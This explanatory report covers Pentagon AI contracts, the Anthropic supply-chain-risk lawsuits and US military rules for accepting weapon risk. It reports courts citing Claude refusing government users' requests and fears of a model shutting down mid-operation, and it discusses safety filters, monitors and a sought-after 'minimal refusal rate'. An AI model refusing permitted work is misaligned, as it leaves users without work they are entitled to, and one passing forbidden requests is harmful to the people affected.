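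OpenAI described four protections when it announced its deal. The contract refers to existing law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The models run only on cloud servers, not on the weapons. OpenAI runs its own safety software around them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argued that this protected better than a usage policy alone. The argument had some merit, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

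Less is known about the other two companies, Google and xAI. Google's classified deal, which The Information reported in April 2026, also covers any lawful government purpose. Under its terms, the model is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard for its model Grok. That month, Hegseth told Amodei that no other Pentagon supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns.

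OpenAI's four terms give a developer very different powers:

| Term | Can the developer measure failures? | Can it stop a use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to law and policy | No | No, but it can complain of a breach |
| Cloud-only deployment | Only if it can see prompts and answers | Only on weapons without a data link, unless it also controls the servers |
| Its own safety software | Yes, if the results reach it | Yes, request by request |
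| Cleared engineers | Yes, in the work they are shown | No, they can only advise |

The reference to law and policy is the weakest of these. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons that pass reviews and tests, so the Pentagon still decides when a model is reliable enough. Amodei had turned down a similar arrangement when he objected to the phrase "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

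OpenAI claimed one advantage, that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. If that reading is right, the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June 2026 would leave OpenAI's models under the 2023 version. OpenAI could still object to a breach only if it found out about it.

### Cloud servers and weapons without a data link

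A drone most needs autonomy when it loses contact with its operator, for example because an enemy has jammed the radio link or a hill blocks it. It must then rely on software installed on board. A cloud-only contract forbids installing the developer's model on the drone, so the model cannot choose targets once the link is lost. This excludes one of the most worrying uses, a drone that hunts people when nobody can call it back.

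Delay also rules out cloud models for some weapons that do have a link. Suppose the data centre takes two seconds to return an answer. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 3.4 kilometres in that time, so a cloud model could not steer an interceptor through its last moments. The model could still choose which interceptor to launch in Michael's 90-second missile scenario.

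The reasoning fails wherever the weapon stays connected to the cloud. The laser in Michael's other scenario would stand on a military base, which can have a cable to a data centre, so a cloud model could aim it all night with no human awake.

It also fails when the model makes its decision before launch. A model on a server could pick a building from satellite images and send the coordinates to an ordinary cruise missile, which needs no further contact. Software would have chosen the target, even though people wouldn't call the missile an AI weapon. A cloud model could also write the code or label the training images for a smaller model that runs on the drone, and some of its errors would end up in the smaller model.

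Depending on the contract's definition, "cloud" may include a rack of servers on a warship. A cloud-only term restricts where the computing happens, but the risk to a bystander depends more on whether a person checks the target.

Central servers make faults easier to correct, because whoever runs them can withdraw a bad model from every user at once. But they also create a risk of common-cause failure, since a single bad update would reach all users together.

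### Safety software and "minimal refusal rates"

Cloud deployment alone does not let the developer see what goes wrong. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude for national security users had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. OpenAI's safety software would give the company real power to stop use if the company can update it and the software can refuse a forbidden request on a classified network.

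The Pentagon seems to have wanted an AI system from OpenAI that would rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in an amended OpenAI contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

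The evidence on OpenAI's account is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, but hours later told the reporters to disregard that. OpenAI also agreed to P00003 in a form that both sides signed on 6 February 2026. The form may refer to a later text with the same number, so OpenAI's account could be true, but the draft would still show what the Pentagon asked for.

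"Minimal refusal rates" is the closest thing to a risk threshold in the contract terms public so far, although it has no number and measures refusals rather than wrongful attacks. Reducing refusals can let through more requests that break the rules. Suppose officers send 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the rules. A strict filter might stop 90 of those 100, along with 300 proper requests. If OpenAI loosened the filter until it stopped only ten proper requests, it might stop only 40 of the forbidden ones. An officer under fire could sensibly prefer the looser filter, but someone should decide how many extra violations to accept in exchange for fewer refusals of proper requests.

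Engineers with security clearances are probably the developer's best means of measuring failures, since they may see classified work that Anthropic never saw. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that under the contracts engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. These engineers can warn an officer that the model handles some situations badly, but they cannot overrule the officer, and secrecy rules would keep them from telling the public or most of their colleagues what they had seen. OpenAI has not published any error rate at which the Pentagon would have to stop using a model, so an engineer who measured a model's error rate would have no agreed limit to compare it with.

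### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, so two courts ruled on what looked like the same decision.

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress passed it out of concern that global trade in information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system, secretly add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Companies can challenge a designation under this law in an ordinary district court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco.

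The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

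### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hidden code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

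Her criticism of the Pentagon's procedure bears on who should measure risk. The Pentagon's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supplier's risk. Instead Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so he had a stake in the negotiations. His four-page memo was dated one business day after his superior, Hegseth, had publicly ordered the designation.

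The government's case also changed. Its lawyers dropped Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. By August they had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But under her ruling, the government may not brand a company a saboteur for setting limits on the use of its product and defending them in public.

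The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers admitted that the order had no legal basis.

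### The Washington ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

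In its final ruling on 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk.

The majority relied partly on Claude's trained refusals. The judges noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down unexpectedly and making an operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

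Trained refusals could cause such a failure even though Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found no sign that the agency suspected Anthropic of malice or even negligence.

The two courts also disagreed about motive and procedure. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

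Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. She had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

At that hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited the same unpredictability to argue that Claude should not control weapons. The judges suggested that it could justify removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems altogether. But the government had to concede in San Francisco that unpredictability applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, which makes it a poor reason for choosing one supplier over another, though still a reason to be careful with every frontier model.

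### What the courts left undecided

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin had set that question aside in March as a matter of public policy. The Washington majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". It asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its judgment, a much easier test to pass than whether the judgment was correct.

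If the Washington ruling stands, it strengthens the executive's claim to accept risk on behalf of the armed forces and allows the Pentagon to treat a supplier's limits as a danger in themselves. But the majority considered the danger that a model would fail to act, while Anthropic's limit on weapons addressed the danger that it would act wrongly. A court could agree with the Pentagon about the first danger without learning how often Claude would pick the wrong target. The ruling also doesn't oblige Anthropic to sell Claude for autonomous weapons or stop Congress from setting its own limit.

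Under the two rulings, a supplier can legally ask for limits, but doing so can be expensive. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader order to contractors. Before she first suspended these measures in March, Anthropic estimated that they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Another developer that doubts its model's reliability might reasonably keep quiet, and the Pentagon would then miss a warning it needs.

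### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

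The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more likely. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in another appeals court while both sides waited for the Washington ruling.

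### The Pentagon's move to other models

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered in early March that Anthropic's products be removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by the beginning of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had been moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software from Palantir, had moved months earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

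These figures come from Michael, who had an incentive to present the move as a success. If they are roughly right, replacing Claude took a little over six months, close to the shortest estimate officers had given Amodei. Anthropic's refusal would then have at most briefly delayed any military use of AI that another company was willing to support.

Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's models. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Michael said in September that he was glad the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon needed software it could use for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". The Pentagon's own testers are now mainly responsible for finding out whether the replacement models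 are any more reliable than Claude.

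## How the Pentagon decides that a weapon is safe enough

The Pentagon had rules for accepting weapon risk long before it bought AI models. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers all kinds of military equipment, and a companion instruction names the official who must accept each level of risk. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review certain weapons that select their own targets. None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for an AI system.

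### From hazard to risk level

*System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard numbered MIL-STD-882E, divides safety work into eight steps. A weapons programme plans the work, lists the hazards, rates the risk from each one, looks for ways to reduce it, applies some of them, checks that they work, gets an official to accept the remaining risk, and keeps monitoring the risk once troops have the weapon. If accidents or users' reports later show that the risk is higher than the programme thought, an official has to accept it again.

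The Pentagon first rates a hazard's severity as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. A marginal mishap makes someone miss at least one working day or does at least $100,000 of damage. A critical one causes a permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in hospital or costs at least $1 million.

Engineers then choose a probability level. The standard defines the levels in words: an "occasional" mishap, for example, is likely to happen at some point in the life of an item. Engineers should use numbers where they have representative data, and an appendix gives example figures. Severity and probability together determine the risk level:

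| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

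A further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can earn it.

The levels are very uneven. "Remote" covers probabilities that differ by up to a factor of 1,000, so a weapon that accidentally kills someone once in 1,100 uses gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000 uses. At the low end, a programme can cut the chance of a death from one in two million to one in two billion and the risk is still rated medium. A programme can use other definitions if its armed service approves them.

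No cell in the matrix means "forbidden". The Pentagon can accept a high risk as well as a medium one, but a high risk needs a more senior signature. For a mishap that could kill, the one-in-a-million line therefore determines who decides whether to accept the risk, not which weapons are safe.

### Who signs for the risk

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, names the officials:

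| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive of the armed service or of the whole Pentagon | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The program manager, who runs one programme | No |

The users' representative is a command that speaks for the troops who will operate the weapon. It is involved throughout the weapon's life and has the same rank as the official who accepts the risk. That official needs the representative's formal agreement to any serious or high risk, which gives the representative something close to a veto.

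The program manager is responsible for the program's cost, schedule and performance. If engineers rate a deadly failure as improbable, the same manager decides whether to accept the risk, and refusing would delay the program. The troops' representative does not have to agree. This is tolerable if the rating is right, because the risk is then very small. But it gives people in the program a reason to find that the probability is just under one in a million.

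The engineers must consider hazards to the public as well as to troops. But nobody in the process speaks for foreign civilians as the users' representative does for soldiers.

The titles may have changed since 2020. In November 2025 Hegseth began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have broader powers.

### Why software gets separate treatment

Because engineers can rarely estimate a failure probability for software, the standard requires more work on software that has more control. These are the requirements when a failure could kill someone:

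| Category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
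| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, but without analysis of the code |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | None |

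If a programme skips any of the work required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or asks a senior official to accept the high risk. The rule is sensible because it treats missing evidence as a risk.

It is less clear what the work would involve for a learned model. Analysing an image classifier's code shows how it multiplies numbers, but not what it will identify as a tank. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that engineers normally check software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. A learned model's specification is only implicit in its training data and objective, so engineers have little to check the model against.

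As a partial remedy, they discuss setting bounds and showing that anything the model does within them is safe. For instance, an engineer might prove that a drone cannot fire outside a given area. The proof would still depend on assumptions that are hard to confirm, such as that the area contains no friendly troops.

The standard's optional guidance has another method, which is to count the barriers between a software defect and a death. The risk is high if the defect can lead directly to a death or would leave no independent barrier in place. It is serious if one barrier would remain, such as an interlock or a human action, medium if two would remain, and low if three would.

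This method suits learned models because it can be used without knowing their error rate. Its weakness is that the barriers may not be independent. An officer who approves whatever the classifier proposes adds no protection, and two classifiers trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake.

### A classifier that might attack friendly troops

Suppose the US Army is buying an armed drone that examines vehicles and attacks those it classifies as enemy. The hazard is that its classifier mistakes an allied vehicle for an enemy one. The resulting mishap, a missile killing the allied crew, would be catastrophic.

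Suppose also that trials point to one attack on a friendly vehicle for every two million vehicles examined. The drone attacks one in 1,000 of the vehicles it examines, and it examines 40,000 in its service life, so it makes 40 attacks. The risk level then depends on the unit:

| Unit | Chance of killing a friendly crew | Probability level | Risk level | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle examined | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |
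| Attack | 1 in 2,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Drone's service life | 1 in 50 | Probable | High | Acquisition executive |

The same drone could go to any of three officials, and in the first case the troops' representative would have no veto. Service life seems the right unit, because the standard's verbal definitions refer to the life of an item. A programme can choose another unit but must document its choice, so a careful reviewer could catch one that makes the drone look safer.

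The software rules make this manipulation harder. If the drone fires before anyone has time to intervene, its classifier falls into the autonomous category and needs the most rigorous work. An honest programme manager would probably conclude that nobody can fully analyse the classifier, and would record a high risk. The decision would then go to the Army's acquisition executive and need the troops' agreement, whichever unit the programme had chosen. A less scrupulous manager might declare the analysis complete because the engineers had read all the code.

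The programme must also try to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the methods. The best is to choose a design that removes the hazard, such as a drone that attacks only the vehicle an operator has picked. Changes to the design, such as a better camera, rank second. Added safety devices, such as a receiver that blocks an attack on any vehicle with a friendly radio beacon, rank third. Warning devices are fourth, and training and procedures are last. For deadly hazards, programmes should avoid relying on training and procedures alone.

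An instruction to "supervise the drone carefully" is therefore among the weakest measures. Kroll and Berzins explain that people who supervise automated systems get tired, lose track of which mode the system is in, come to depend on it and lose their own skills through lack of practice.

If the radio beacon stopped 99 in 100 of the wrongful attacks, the chance of one over a drone's life would fall from one in 50 to one in 5,000. The risk would drop from high to serious, and a program executive officer could accept it. But if a whole battalion had loaded the wrong beacon codes, the safeguard would fail for all its vehicles on the same day, and the matrix has no row for simultaneous failures.

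### Where the developer comes in

The company that trained the classifier never signs off on the risk. Under the standard, it is a contractor or a supplier to one, and its job is to provide evidence. The contractor and the program manager document the approach to safety together. Both can see the hazard database, and the government gets rights to use the data in it. Safety requirements for the main contractor must also apply to its suppliers, so a developer that sells a model through another company may still have to provide test results.

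How much safety work a developer has to do depends on the contract. The Department of Defense lists optional tasks, such as a detailed analysis of hazards across the whole system, which a contractor must do only if the contract names them. Contractors bidding for the work can recommend more tasks and give their reasons.

This process could handle a warning like Amodei's. If Anthropic's model were part of a weapon, the company could report that the model sometimes behaves unpredictably, an engineer could record this as a hazard, and a named official would have to accept or refuse the risk. Anthropic would have no veto over that decision, but the official could not later claim ignorance of the hazard. The record would be more useful if it included an error rate.

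This applies only to weapons programmes that use the standard. A contractor has to follow the standard only if its contract requires it, and an agreement to supply a general-purpose model for office work, intelligence and planning may not include that requirement.

### One failure in a million fuzes

The Pentagon does set numerical limits for fuzes, which detonate munitions. A fuze must not go off while soldiers are carrying, loading or firing the munition. *MIL-STD-1316E* limits the failure rate of its safety system in each phase:

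| Phase | Fuzes that may arm too early | Fuzes that may go off too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Until it is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 | As few as practical |

A 2017 revision has replaced that edition, but *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation by an Army fuze specialist, gives the same limits.

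These limits apply to each individual fuze, so the risk for a whole stockpile is easy to calculate. If the Army stored and moved 100,000 shells whose fuzes just met the first limit, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The limits are meant to protect friendly forces. They stop applying once the munition is far enough away that those forces no longer need protection, so they don't protect people near the target.

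To show that a fuze meets the limit, engineers estimate how often each part fails rather than testing millions of fuzes. They combine the estimates in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to an accident. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. One safeguard might respond to the acceleration of launch and another to the spin of the shell, since a shell dropped in a warehouse is unlikely to experience both.

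Redington explains that Army guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100%. If an independent safeguard keeps the overall risk below the limit, engineers can assume that the software always fails and skip the analysis of how, because the safety case doesn't depend on it.

Safeguards that work independently of the AI are a good way to handle some of the risks of an AI weapon. If a mechanical lock keeps a drone's missile unarmed until the drone is ten kilometres from its base, a classifier error on the runway hardly matters. These safeguards work less well against misidentified targets, because detecting that a vehicle is hostile is beyond the kind of simple sensor that can detect that a shell has left the gun. Beacons can help identify allied vehicles, but ambulances and family cars don't carry them.

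The fuze review boards also insist on knowing exactly how a fuze works, with "no secret sauce", as Redington puts it. No developer can currently meet that demand for a frontier model, even by disclosing everything it knows.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to have appropriate safety engineering in line with MIL-STD-882E. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve each weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it.

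The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, on whether to develop an autonomous weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second, on whether to field it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post, so he votes only on development.

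At the first review, officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. The design must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second review, officials look for test results, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a system for monitoring the weapon in use.

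A weapon needs new reviews if a change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved. This rule is important for AI because an updated model may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. But the rule applies only to substantial changes, and someone has to judge whether a model update is substantial.

A working group supports the senior officials, and its members must all be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. A developer can supply evidence to the group but cannot be a member.

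### What "appropriate" human judgement means

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where to send a group of drones, for how long and against what kind of vehicle, and then let the drones select individual targets.

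The vagueness is useful because a rule requiring a human decision before every shot would prohibit defences like the one in Michael's missile scenario. But it is also hard to prove that any particular weapon breaks such a vague rule. A limit on how many attacks a drone may make, or how long it may operate, before a person checks it again would be much easier to enforce.

### Testing without a pass mark

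The written testing rules are demanding. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon. If the weapon is changed after initial operational testing, they must test that critical safety features still work. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

Testers have no pass mark. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the standard of testing must be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. An official could reasonably conclude that a drone that targets people needs stronger evidence than a laser that shoots at drones, but could not tell how much stronger that evidence must be.

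The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For the AI, officials are to write testable requirements for putting the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice, and testers are to confirm that it is robust "according to design requirements". Testers therefore judge the AI, the least predictable part of these weapons, mainly against its designers' own requirements.

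The directive has no numerical limit, perhaps because no single number could suit every autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon's fuze standard sets different limits for different circumstances, and the Pentagon could do the same for autonomous weapons, with one limit for those that shoot at missiles over the sea and a stricter one for those that attack vehicles in a town. Whether tests could show that a weapon met a very strict limit is a separate, statistical question.

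### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons do not need the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects. Autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones are also exempt, provided that they target only objects and an operator can intervene. For bases and crewed platforms, the incoming attack must also be too sudden or too large to handle otherwise. Exempt weapons can still cause harm, since the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 did this kind of defensive work. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

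Michael's laser for defending a base against drones would probably be exempt if an operator were watching it, but in his scenario everyone is asleep, so it would need the senior reviews. A shield against missiles aimed at American cities might also need them, because it would defend a country, not just a base or a ship.

Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the Pentagon saw no need to add them to the directive. The exclusion of cyber weapons matters more now that frontier models can break into computer systems.

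In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews at the request of one of the officials who conduct them. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Some such power is reasonable, because the reviews could delay a weapon until it is too late to use it. But waivers are most likely during a war, when thorough testing is also difficult and the reviews would therefore be most valuable.

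Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), analysts at the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that they knew of no weapon that had gone through the original 2012 version of the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the reviews were secret.

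The 2023 revision added a flowchart and the working group. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these changes made the process clearer without imposing major new limits. Clarity helps safety as well as speed, because officials are less likely to avoid a review they understand.

### Fewer testers and more pressure for speed

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 people to about 45. Congress had created the office in the 1980s, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether it worked. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant, and the armed services do run most of the tests themselves.

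But Directive 3000.09 gives the office a large role. It oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards. With half the people, it will have to examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely, just as the Pentagon is buying more autonomous ones.

In the AI strategy memo he issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In the same memo, he demanded "any lawful use" wording in contracts and called for the Pentagon to start using new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The memo also provided for a body that could waive requirements not set by statute.

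Commentators disagree about whether the strategy weakened the rule on human judgement. It did not cancel Directive 3000.09, and the White House would be unlikely to have ordered an update five months later if it had. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the power to waive requirements might extend to it. Even without a formal waiver, an official ordered to treat delay as the greater danger will probably require less testing than before to reach "sufficient confidence".

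### The order to revise the directive

The presidential order of June 2026 was part of a push to speed up AI adoption by the armed forces and security agencies (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The order's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was 3 September.

Much of the debate about the update concerns definitions. Tan (2026) takes a middle position in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that the existing definitions need updating rather than replacing. If "autonomous" applied only to weapons that no human supervises, many weapons would no longer need senior review. If the directive covered software that selects targets for people to approve, as CSIS recommends, many more systems would need testing under its rules.

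It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A directive normally remains in force until the Pentagon cancels or replaces it, as it replaced the 2012 version in 2023. The 2023 version is therefore probably still in force in December 2026.

### A command that buys and uses drones

Hegseth has also begun to change who buys autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September in a speech at the Quantico Marine base.

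The command does not fully exist yet. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the Pentagon aims for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Under the memo, dated 30 November, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation. The command's stated mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", with no mention of reliability.

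The Pentagon wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would probably include buying equipment as the Army or Navy does. This could remove a safeguard in the safety standard, which lets the buyer accept a serious risk only if the users' representative agrees. If one command both buys drones and fights with them, those two officials may have the same boss. But a commander who will have to use the drones also has good reason to reject bad ones. An outside tester would be the obvious check on such a command, which makes the cuts to the testing office more worrying.

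### Recording the "risk of inaction"

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 5 November 2026. When a request to use these defences is delayed or denied, the officials who made it must record this as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the defences. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote. The memo still refers to legal reviews, which go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

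The idea behind the record is sound, because the safety standard's matrix leaves out the harm of going without a weapon. An official who delays a laser for six months should have to consider the attacks the laser might have stopped.

One of the two risks is easier to see than the other. A denied request has a date and a name attached, while a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting a friendly helicopter is an estimate, and the accident may never happen during the official's posting. If superiors count the denials but not the doubtful approvals, officials will learn to approve. A fair record would state both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year at that base, and name the person who accepted each one.

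## Error rates accepted in combat: Patriot missiles in Iraq and target lists in Gaza

The Pentagon's rules name the officials who may accept a weapon's risk but give no failure rate for AI. The error rate an armed force tolerates in war may become clear only when someone counts the mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, two of the 11 targets that US Patriot missile batteries attacked were friendly aircraft. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army knew that about one name in ten on a computer-generated target list was wrong and used the list anyway. The Israeli military denies using AI in this way. In both cases, the armed force using the system decided how much error to accept.

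### A firing mode borrowed from nuclear war

Patriot is an air-defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the origin of its automatic mode. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of mistaken shots because a missed warhead might destroy a city. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and radar tracks are harder to tell apart.

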